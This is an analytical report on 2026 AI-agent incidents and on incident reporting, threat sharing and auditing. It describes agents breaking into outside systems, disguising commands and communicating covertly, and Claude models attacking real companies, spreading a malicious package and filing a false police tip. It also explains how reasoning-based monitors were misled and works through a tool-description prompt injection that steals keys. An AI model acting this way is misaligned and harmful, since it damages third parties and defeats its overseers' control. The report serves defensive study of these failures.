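OpenAI needed more than a week to find everything that was running on a family of research models it had built itself. It blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported every workload using those models as shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model itself. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family.

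OpenAI has since restricted outgoing connections across its research systems and required virtual machines for high-risk code, with two separate layers of network control. To address what went wrong in June, it set a new rule for the most serious alerts. Once an alert reaches the people on duty, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building tools that would end a test if nobody answers the alert.

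OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It claims the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI designed the system after studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence that the system would catch a different one.

In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had disguised commands it was running, always on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records, but in either case an investigator would want the host's log to compare with the agent's transcript.

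Outsiders have checked OpenAI's account of the missed warnings less than its account of the attack. METR did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*, investigators reported in September that the agents had communicated through more than ten previously undisclosed websites.

### Anthropic's open network

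OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. In each test, a Claude model was told to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

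The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm whose test environment it was using, it did have access. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look. Three models responded in different ways:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. It did so in four separate runs and reached several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
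- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials Claude then used.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar criticised the company for not detecting the earliest of these incidents for about three months and for starting to look only after OpenAI's disclosure.

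In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, including an incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents of similar severity. The first search had covered every run that Anthropic believed could have had internet access, but Anthropic was wrong about which runs those were. The strength of a company's report that it found nothing depends on which records it searched and how it chose them.

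Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The outside tests have resumed under new rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* states that a test environment should by default have no internet access, and that its only outside connection should be to the model, with the keys for that connection kept outside the environment. Testers should also verify the configuration before every evaluation, which would have exposed the mistake.

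### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, a Claude model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to recall seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. The site's filter marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* reports the police's account. Anthropic told them it had discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It informed them nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

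The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. It had been told to carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, and was not taking part in a hacking test. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* says the instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms.

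Whoever set the agent's limits had considered accounts and destructive submissions, but not a form that accepts witness statements. A deny-by-default rule would have let the agent read pages but blocked it from sending anything. A test that needed to submit forms could have used copies of the pages.

Anthropic published the case on 9 October with several others in which models misused websites. In one, Mythos 5 was trying to identify the location in a photograph and used access tokens it had found to get data from a government property map. In another, it took data from a state agency's site without paying the required fee. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

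The company has stopped running some of these tests and moved others offline. It has also heavily restricted what models can do with some of its web tools and built software to detect and block this kind of behaviour. The US government now requires AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents.

### Security lapse or misbehaving model

People who have studied these incidents disagree about whether the main fault was in the security around the models or in the models themselves.

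In July, Anthropic favoured the first explanation. It called its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developer intends. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, so it treated real systems as part of the exercise. Some early accounts of the OpenAI incident were similar. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents may not have seen their actions as cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also saw no malicious intent, though he was talking about OpenAI as a company.

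OpenAI describes its agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. METR's evidence supports this, because agents joined the attack after recognising it was outside their work. The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, including what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training produced them.

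Anthropic changed its view on 9 September. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence the models saw to test whether they would act differently.

Making it clearer that the internet was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, although the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown single results from the incident without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, which it calls biased reasoning. Anthropic also found recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

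Of the other two models, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its earlier decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, may have been luck.

Anthropic's revision is credible partly because it made the company look worse. OpenAI's description of its incident as an "outlier scenario" is less credible. The company's review of the research model's training found that cheating, probing of off-limits systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication all became more common as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. OpenAI could have measured these trends before July.

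Both explanations are partly right. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet. The security explanation is more useful to an operator, who can't retrain a rented model but can cut off its network access. Motive matters more to a developer, because a model that explains away evidence in a test may do the same in a customer's system.

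### Enforced limits and faster discovery

Anthropic's incidents are strong evidence for enforcing limits outside the model. The only safeguard against Claude using the internet was a sentence in the prompt, and that sentence was false. It may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real companies as fictional. Blocking the connection would have kept Claude off the internet regardless of what it believed.

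The OpenAI case shows that blocking the direct connection may not be enough. OpenAI had enforced limits, but the agents got around them through a service they were allowed to use. An operator therefore needs to trace where each permitted service can connect and assume that a capable agent will find flaws in it. OpenAI now wants several independent controls for each purpose, so that one flaw does not expose the whole system.

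The delays in discovering these incidents are evidence that better monitoring is needed. In three of the cases, an outside party's ordinary defences acted before the developer knew of the incident. Hugging Face contained the break-in, the software registry's security systems removed Mythos 5's package, and a spam filter stopped the false tip. The developers found out between nine days and seven months after the events. Anthropic acknowledged that watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

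When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the three main incidents, those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents. A monitor that checks where network traffic is going would be harder to mislead in this way, since it doesn't use the model's explanation.

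Monitoring also depends on someone being willing to act, as the June alert at OpenAI showed. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a sensible response because staff no longer need to prove something is wrong before pausing a test.

### Why these cases give no rate for ordinary products

The known incidents are not a random sample, because most come from two companies that searched their records and published what they found. One of them started searching because of the other. A company that has not searched will have nothing to disclose. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote after the July announcements that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report documents dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, which suggests that the famous cases are a small part of the total. Anthropic's September assessment also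 leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

The cases are also not all independent. Anthropic's four break-ins all happened in tests built by the same partner, with the network left open by mistake, so they are closer to one security failure than to four.

The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are of little use for estimating how often such incidents happen. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At OpenAI, about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents in the July tests joined the attack, probably between 1% and 4%. The second rate is hundreds of times higher than the first. But many of Anthropic's runs may have had no open connection, so the models in them had no opportunity to cause an incident. OpenAI's agents recruited and helped one another, so their decisions were not independent.

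The break-ins are a poor guide to ordinary use because the developers had told the models to attack something and had removed the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in its products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It also found that its auto-review system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the transcripts it tested. Anthropic says that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. The companies obtained these results themselves, after they knew what to look for, but the results make it likely that a deployed product would have done less damage.

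Newer models may behave better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how far the result applies to real systems.

The false tip is the case most like everyday work. A small, inexpensive model was browsing ordinary web pages, and nobody had asked it to attack anything. Classifiers that look for hacking would have been unlikely to stop it from filling in a form. The tip did almost no harm, and Anthropic took 72 days to find it. An operator whose agents use the web should expect mistakes of this kind, though nobody yet knows how often they happen.

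## Sharing threat intelligence between developers, governments and operators

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, techniques, weaknesses and incidents that helps others prevent or detect similar attacks. Much of its value comes from combining partial records, because one organisation rarely holds all the evidence after a break-in. After the July 2026 break-in, for example, Hugging Face had the server logs and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts.

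### What each party sees

A developer serves many customers, so it can notice when the same planted instruction turns up in hundreds of their sessions. But it usually can't see what a tool call did inside a customer's systems, and its contracts may restrict how much of each session it can read. An operator knows which files its agent changed and which payments went out, but not whether other companies have suffered the same attack.

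Governments learn about hostile campaigns from intelligence work, police investigations and victims' reports. In August 2026 the NSA and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to probe Siemens S7 controllers, which run industrial machinery, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026). The attackers had disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools, so a factory that found one might not have suspected a campaign. SC Media's *One report, many missions* gives a similar example, in which one company notices odd logins, a second finds malware and a third has an outage, and the events look isolated until somebody compares them.

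### What they can share, and how long it stays useful

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (NIST, 2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. After an attack, an operator may need to warn others within hours and file the formal report when it knows more.

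| What to share | Example | Roughly how long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The address a malicious tool sends data to | Hours to weeks |
| Technique | Hiding instructions in a tool's description | Months to years |
| Weakness | A flaw in a package store that lets agents onto the internet | Until everyone affected has fixed it |
| Incident | An agent published private code | Hours as a warning, years as a lesson |
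| Near-miss | An agent tried to publish private code and the policy engine refused | Months to years, especially alongside similar cases |

Indicators lose their value fastest because an attacker can switch to a new address in minutes, while finding a new technique takes more work. Information about a weakness is most useful to defenders before they have fixed it, which is also when it would help an attacker most.

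Suppose an attacker hits ten new operators a day with the same malicious tool. If a warning takes three days to reach other operators, 30 more will be attacked before it arrives, compared with about one if it takes three hours. According to FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, the FBI's new strategy aims to cut the time between detecting a threat and notifying partners from days to hours, and from hours to minutes. Operators also need someone ready to act on the warning when it arrives.

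### One report, from discovery to use

Suppose an insurance company's agent uses a tool called `pdf-helper` to turn claim forms into text. An attacker takes over the supplier's account and publishes version 2.4. The tool's description, which the model reads, now includes an instruction for agents to copy any keys they can find into a field called `notes`, which the tool then sends to the attacker.

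1. **Discovery.** At 09:10 on Monday, the insurer's network gateway refuses a connection from the tool to an unfamiliar address and raises an alert. Staff pause the agent, revoke every key that the agent or tool could have read, and find the hidden instruction.
2. **Report.** By 13:00 they have sent a sharing body the tool's name, version and fingerprint, the address, the wording of the instruction and the relevant log entries. They also explain that the gateway stopped the transfer.
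3. **Checking.** The sharing body runs version 2.4 in a sandbox and sees the same behaviour. Without this check, a mistaken or malicious report could lead hundreds of companies to remove a harmless product.
4. **Removing details.** Staff at the sharing body delete the insurer's name, its customers' data, and the names of its internal servers. They replace exact times with the date, because a time could help someone identify the insurer.
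5. **Marking.** They label the alert under the Traffic Light Protocol, a common scheme for marking who may see a report. Red means only the named recipients, amber means recipients' organisations and clients who need to know, green means the wider community, and clear means anyone. The alert goes out as amber at 17:00. On Wednesday, after the public registry has removed version 2.4, the sharing body publishes a clear version without the instruction's exact wording, which other attackers could copy.
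6. **Use.** A hospital that runs the same tool receives the amber alert and changes its controls.

| Control | Before the alert | After the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | `pdf-helper`, any version | `pdf-helper` removed, and one reviewed version of another converter added |
| File permissions | Everything in the agent's working folder | Only the folder of incoming forms, which holds no keys |
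| Credentials | Keys stored in the working folder | Old keys revoked, and new ones held by the policy engine |
| Network | The tool can contact any website | The new converter has no network access |
| Monitoring | No rule about tool arguments | Alerts for the reported fingerprint and address, and for any argument that looks like a key |

The hospital also searches its old logs for the address, since the attacker may already have the hospital's keys. The rule about the fingerprint and address would miss a version 2.5 that used a new address. The rule about arguments that look like keys could catch that version, but it will raise more false alarms.

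The hospital could let software apply such alerts automatically, provided they can only remove permissions. If an alert could also add a tool, an attacker who broke into the sharing body could install malware at every member. Progent places the same restriction on automatic changes to its own rules. A person should still confirm the removal of any tool that patient care depends on.

### The channels and what they have produced

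| Channel | What it offers | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS, run by a US non-profit | A catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies | Public and usable |
| OWASP's lists, from a software-security non-profit | The main risks in applications built on language models, and in agents | Public and usable |
| CISA's AI collaboration playbook (January 2025) | A checklist and procedure for voluntary reports to CISA | Public and usable, though it contains no threat information itself |
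| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers | Exchange among members about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities | Active, but mostly private |
| Gold Eagle, a US Treasury clearinghouse | Help for companies and agencies to find and patch weaknesses | New |
| Voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA | Details of control incidents and near-misses | Open since October 2026 |
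| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Confidential reports and shared defences | A proposal |
| US–China notification mechanism | Warnings about AI incidents that affect national security | Announced in outline |

An operator can use ATLAS and OWASP's lists today, for example to check whether its monitoring covers each known technique. But they change too slowly to warn the hospital about `pdf-helper` on Monday afternoon, so the hospital needs a sharing body that accepts reports and sends out alerts within hours.

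The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in 2025 to exchange this kind of information. The exchange's findings are mostly private, so outsiders can't judge how useful it is. Operators aren't members, so they benefit only if developers act on the information or pass it on.

SAFE would be open to a wider group. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that more than 120 technology organisations in Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance proposed it on 4 August 2026. The draft calls for confidential reports of incidents and near-misses, prompt notice to affected organisations, and governance that no single vendor controls. SAFE might also publish tests, detection rules and policies that software can read, so the hospital would not have to write its own. Its backers have asked the public for help with the guidelines.

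Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that SAFE is needed because existing systems for reporting software flaws don't suit agents. When a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have, there may be no flaw to catalogue or patch. He expects near-misses to be the most valuable reports, since an agent that tests a limit and fails never makes the news. He is probably right, but an operator whose policy engine refuses thousands of calls a day would have to report only the refusals that suggest an agent was trying to get around a limit.

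In July 2026 the White House announced a group for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about security weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Gold Eagle has a similar purpose. Both are better suited to software flaws, which somebody can patch, than to an agent's unexpected behaviour.

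Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026). Later that week, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for such incidents. The channel's value will depend partly on when each side has to use it. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that countries need thresholds that work under real conditions and trigger a warning early enough for others to help contain the problem. Without agreed thresholds, a government could decide that an embarrassing incident doesn't qualify.

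### What the October 2026 practices ask for

The last three of the ten practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA cover reporting. National Law Review summarises them:

- **Practice 8, affected parties.** Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target. They should give those parties' responders timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with the other companies involved in building and testing the agent.
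- **Practice 9, government.** Developers should first meet their legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. They should then voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. These reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why.
- **Practice 10, the public.** Developers should publish details where appropriate. The Vanguard USA adds that they should do so as early as feasible.

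Under practice 8, OpenAI would have to notify both Hugging Face and the users whose exposed credentials OpenAI's agents used. Practice 9 emphasises the agent's behaviour, which is useful because an ordinary breach report might describe only the stolen data.

CISA recently lacked a clear channel for outside reports. A researcher who found the agency's cloud keys in a public code repository sent nine emails that went unanswered. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), CISA learned of the problem on 15 May 2026, when a journalist asked about it. In July, CISA and four allied agencies advised software suppliers to publish a contact for such reports, keep it separate from customer support, and acknowledge reports within two or three business days. A company that runs agents could do the same, since an outsider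 may be the first to notice that an agent has misbehaved.

### Who has to report

In the United States, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has made the strongest demands. In early October 2026, it said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). This followed Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website. The task force's leaders then warned companies in a statement that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

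These statements created no new legal duty. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting on 15 October, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Under the official summary in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to develop ways for laboratories to send "early warnings and systemized notifications" about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. A developer that hides an incident could therefore face action under existing law, even without a specific reporting deadline.

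That may change, because the task force's charter asks whether laboratories should have a legal duty to notify the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton said on 17 October that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The charter's adoption started a 120-day period for the work, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). That period would end in mid-February 2027. On 12 November Michael described progress on national reporting standards, according to a task force statement reported by CNA.

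The main laws so far have narrower scope:

| Law | Who must report | What, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code gives 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents", to the state's emergency services office | 15 days, with a 24-hour duty to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger |
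| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents, to the state | 72 hours |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (2022) | Critical infrastructure companies | Major cyber incidents, to CISA | 72 hours, once CISA's rule takes effect |

SC Media reports that CISA is still working on the final rule for the 2022 act. The other three laws in the table apply to developers of powerful models, so the insurer in the invented case would probably not have to report under any of them. It might still have duties under data-protection or insurance law.

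The laws also leave out many of the incidents that developers have disclosed. Most kinds of critical safety incident under California's law involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to Philadelphia police probably wouldn't qualify. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a much broader test. Before releasing a system, developers would write a case for why it doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, and developers would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

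A short reporting deadline helps less if it starts only when the developer discovers the incident. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip after 81 days. A 24-hour rule would have cut that only to 73 days, because Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip.

Under all the laws in the table, reports go to governments, so a victim depends on the developer or an official to pass on the warning. An operator can write a notification deadline into its contract with the developer, but someone whose website an agent breaks into has no such contract. Lawmakers should therefore set a separate deadline for notifying victims and allow a short delay if a warning would endanger an investigation.

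### Whether US legal protection has lapsed

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015, protects US companies that share information about cyber threats. It is separate from the agency CISA. Congress has extended the law through 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

*President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists the protections in the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Competition law doesn't apply when companies share cybersecurity information with each other. The act also protects companies from liability for monitoring their own systems for cybersecurity purposes. They keep trade-secret protection and legal privilege when they share information, and the public can't obtain it through freedom-of-information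 requests. Federal agencies may use the information they receive only for cybersecurity purposes.

The act has lapsed twice, during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and briefly in early 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long-term renewal over free-speech concerns. A defence bill passed by the House would extend the act through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November.

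Industry groups warn that another lapse of the act would be serious, and say the government has told them that Gold Eagle depends on it. But the first lapse appears to have had only a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protection, and the renewal signed in February 2026 did apply retroactively, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A long lapse with no renewal expected could have a larger effect.

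Even while the act is in force, it may not protect every useful report about an agent. It covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", which would include the address that `pdf-helper` contacted. It less clearly covers a report that a model filled in a police form when nobody was attacking or defending a computer. The House bill would add a legal definition of AI to the act, but reports about an agent's behaviour might still need separate protection.

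### Obstacles to sharing, and the remedies on offer

**Legal liability.** A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. National Law Review advises companies to have lawyers direct some investigations so that the findings stay privileged. Privilege protects the company, but it may also keep the most useful details from other operators.

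The task force moved towards incentives in November, though accounts of its proposal differ. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that it encouraged regulators not to act against companies whose defences AI-driven attacks had overwhelmed. Shorouk News (2026), an Egyptian outlet relaying Bloomberg, reports that an unnamed official described 12-month limits on liability, meant to get AI companies to report serious incidents.

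The first version of the task force's proposal helps victims, while the second could help the company whose agent caused the harm. Relief for victims with reasonable defences removes a reason to hide an attack. Broad relief for developers would weaken their reason to prevent one, and would be hard to reconcile with Clayton's October statement that companies are responsible for what their products do. A better rule would stop regulators from using a report filed promptly and honestly as evidence against the company that filed it, but let them act on other evidence. Neither version of the proposal would by itself stop private lawsuits.

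Large developers compete with each other, so regulators may be suspicious of private agreements between them. The 2015 act's exemption from competition law would probably cover two developers that exchange details of an attacker's server, but probably not an agreement to delay the release of models that had failed a safety test. Developers would need clearer permission from competition authorities to make that kind of agreement.

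Transcripts of an agent's reasoning can reveal trade secrets about how its developer trained it. A developer could share only the tool calls and their results, which are enough for an operator to write a detection rule. But the explanation of the agent's behaviour called for in practice 9 may require the reasoning. An independent investigator could read the full transcripts in confidence and publish the conclusions, as METR did after the Hugging Face break-in.

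Sharing details of an attack can help other attackers use it. Researchers often wait for a patch before publishing the details of an ordinary software flaw. This works less well when a certain wording reliably hijacks a model, because the developer may never fix the problem completely. The sharing body can give the wording to trusted members and publish only a detection rule, though a skilled attacker may be able to work out the wording from the rule.

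A US company could end up reporting one agent incident to too many recipients. If its agent broke into a power supplier, it might report to CISA, NIST and the NSA, and later to whatever system Michael builds. CISA handles most cyber reports but has no place on the task force, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). SC Media proposes that companies file one complete report with CISA, which would pass it to other agencies with its legal protections intact. This would leave engineers more time to deal with the incident, but it would work for control incidents only if the form covered the agent's behaviour as well as the breach.

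Developers may not know which hostile groups are trying to use their models, because that information is often classified. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre to combine government and industry information. She points to June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks. Anthropic disputed the decision, and she argues that the two sides had no shared facts or standard process for settling the dispute. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed a similar "federal fusion point".

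A fusion centre could help developers recognise a hostile group among millions of customers. Trust may be its hardest problem, because developers would be giving candid information to a government that can take their products off the market. Written limits on how agencies may use that information would help, like those the 2015 act already sets for information about cyber threats. The centre would do less for the insurer and the hospital, whose staff may lack security clearances. To help them, it would also have to publish unclassified indicators in time for them to block the next attack.

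## Continuous oversight and periodic audits compared

Continuous oversight is the daily work of monitoring agents and acting on alerts. When an operator's own staff do this, they may miss their own mistakes, because they chose the permissions, wrote the monitoring rules and decided which alerts to ignore. A periodic audit is usually done by someone who doesn't run the system.

| | Continuous oversight | Periodic audit |
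|---|---|---|
| Question | Is something going wrong now? | Are the controls well designed, and did people follow them? |
| Evidence | Live logs and alerts | Policies, settings, interviews and samples of old logs |
| Who does it | The operator's software and staff | Someone from outside the team, and often outside the company |
| Speed | Seconds to days | Months |
| How it fails | Staff dismiss a real alert, or nobody wrote a rule for the harm | The auditor samples the wrong records, or the system changes after the visit |

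An organisation can do well at continuous oversight and badly at periodic audits, or the reverse. In June 2026, OpenAI staff received a correct alert but let the test continue, so faster monitoring would not have helped. An auditor who reviewed how staff handled serious alerts might have noticed that they had no deadline for ruling out a real problem.

### How long a fault goes unseen

Suppose an engineer accidentally gives the GitHub assistant read access to the payroll repository, and only an audit would reveal the mistake. If audits are yearly and the mistake is equally likely on any day, it will go unnoticed for six months on average, and for up to twelve.

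That assumes the auditor always finds the fault. If T is the time between audits and d is the chance that any one audit finds it:

average delay = T × (1/d − 1/2)

| Time between checks | Every check finds the fault | Half of checks find it |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 6 months | 18 months |
| Three months | 6 weeks | 4.5 months |
| A week | 3.5 days | 10.5 days |

For lasting faults such as an excess permission, a quarterly check that misses the fault half the time still finds it sooner, on average, than a perfect yearly check. A simple weekly comparison of the assistant's settings with its approved list is hard to improve on for these faults.

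Short events are different. Suppose a planted instruction makes the assistant publish private code for two days, and then the attacker removes the instruction. A one-day audit at a random time of year has about a 0.5% chance of falling during the event. Otherwise, the auditor has to find it in the logs:

chance of discovery = chance the logs survive × chance the auditor examines an affected session

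If the operator deletes full logs after 90 days, a yearly audit has about a 25% chance of taking place while the logs of a given problem still exist. The table assumes that the auditor then reads a random 5% of sessions and recognises the problem on sight.

| Sessions affected | Logs kept for 90 days | Logs kept for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 5% |
| 20 | 16% | 64% |

An auditor can improve these odds by using software to search every surviving log entry for, say, private code going to a public repository. But the search finds only the kinds of harm the auditor thought to look for, and by then the code has already leaked.

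### What faster checking can't mend

Continuous monitoring doesn't help if nobody has defined the harm it should detect. The Claude model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police had no explicit instruction against submitting forms, so a monitor that compared its actions with its instructions might not have raised an alert. An auditor might have found the gap by asking what the agent could send and to whom, but one who checked only whether staff had followed the written rules would have missed it too.

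An operator may also have reasons not to look for problems. A manager who has promised to launch an agent next month gains little from finding a reason to delay. If the company must report an incident only after discovering it, searching old logs can also create work and legal risk.

Outsiders have less to lose than insiders by criticising a company's reasoning. In May 2026, METR reviewed the research and development section of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR argued that a survey of model use gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. It also thought the argument left out the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research. Monitoring software would not have found these problems, because they were in the argument rather than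 in any agent's activity.

### Precedents from security and accounting

US government computer security moved towards continuous checking long before AI agents. *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011), better known as SP 800-137, explains how to set up a monitoring programme. NIST's glossary entry *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)* uses "continuous" to mean that controls and risks are checked often enough to support decisions about them. An operator might check an agent's tool calls every second, the agent's permissions every week and staff training once a year.

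NIST (2011) also treats monitoring as more than watching activity. It says a monitoring strategy should include checking whether all security controls still work, tracking all computer equipment and software, and controlling changes to systems. An auditor would otherwise do some of this work.

Continuous monitoring also changed how agencies get permission to run a system. A senior official must authorise the system by accepting its security risks, and agencies traditionally renewed this authorisation at least every three years. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, officials can instead keep an authorisation in force based on monitoring results. The control text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-7* adds that some controls may need checking more often than others. An operator could treat an agent's permissions the same way, letting them lapse if monitoring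 results stop arriving.

Accountants call their version of continuous oversight "continuous auditing." In 1991 Vasarhelyi and Halper described an early example at AT&T Bell Laboratories, in which software took measurements from a large billing system and alerted auditors to any that looked wrong. The auditors could examine problems as they arose instead of sampling old records at the end of the year.

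The evidence that these methods improved results is weaker than their long use might suggest. SP 800-137 is a guideline and does not measure whether agencies that followed it had fewer breaches. SC Magazine's *NIST releases continuous monitoring guidance* reported that a mature programme would help companies move from "compliance-driven to data-driven risk management", but this was an aim, not a result. In accounting, surveys by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners have found smaller fraud losses at organisations that actively monitor their data, and also at those that hold surprise audits. Well-run organisations probably do both, so the surveys can't show how much either method achieves by itself.

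### Why a review of an agent goes out of date

An auditor examines a particular combination of model, tools, permissions and instructions. If the operator later adds a tool server that holds its own GitHub key, the agent may gain authority without anyone editing its permissions list. A developer can also replace the model behind a rented service.

If an agent undergoes one important change a month on average, at random times, the chance that it has had none since its last audit is about 37% after one month and 5% after three. A yearly certificate would therefore almost certainly be out of date before it expired.

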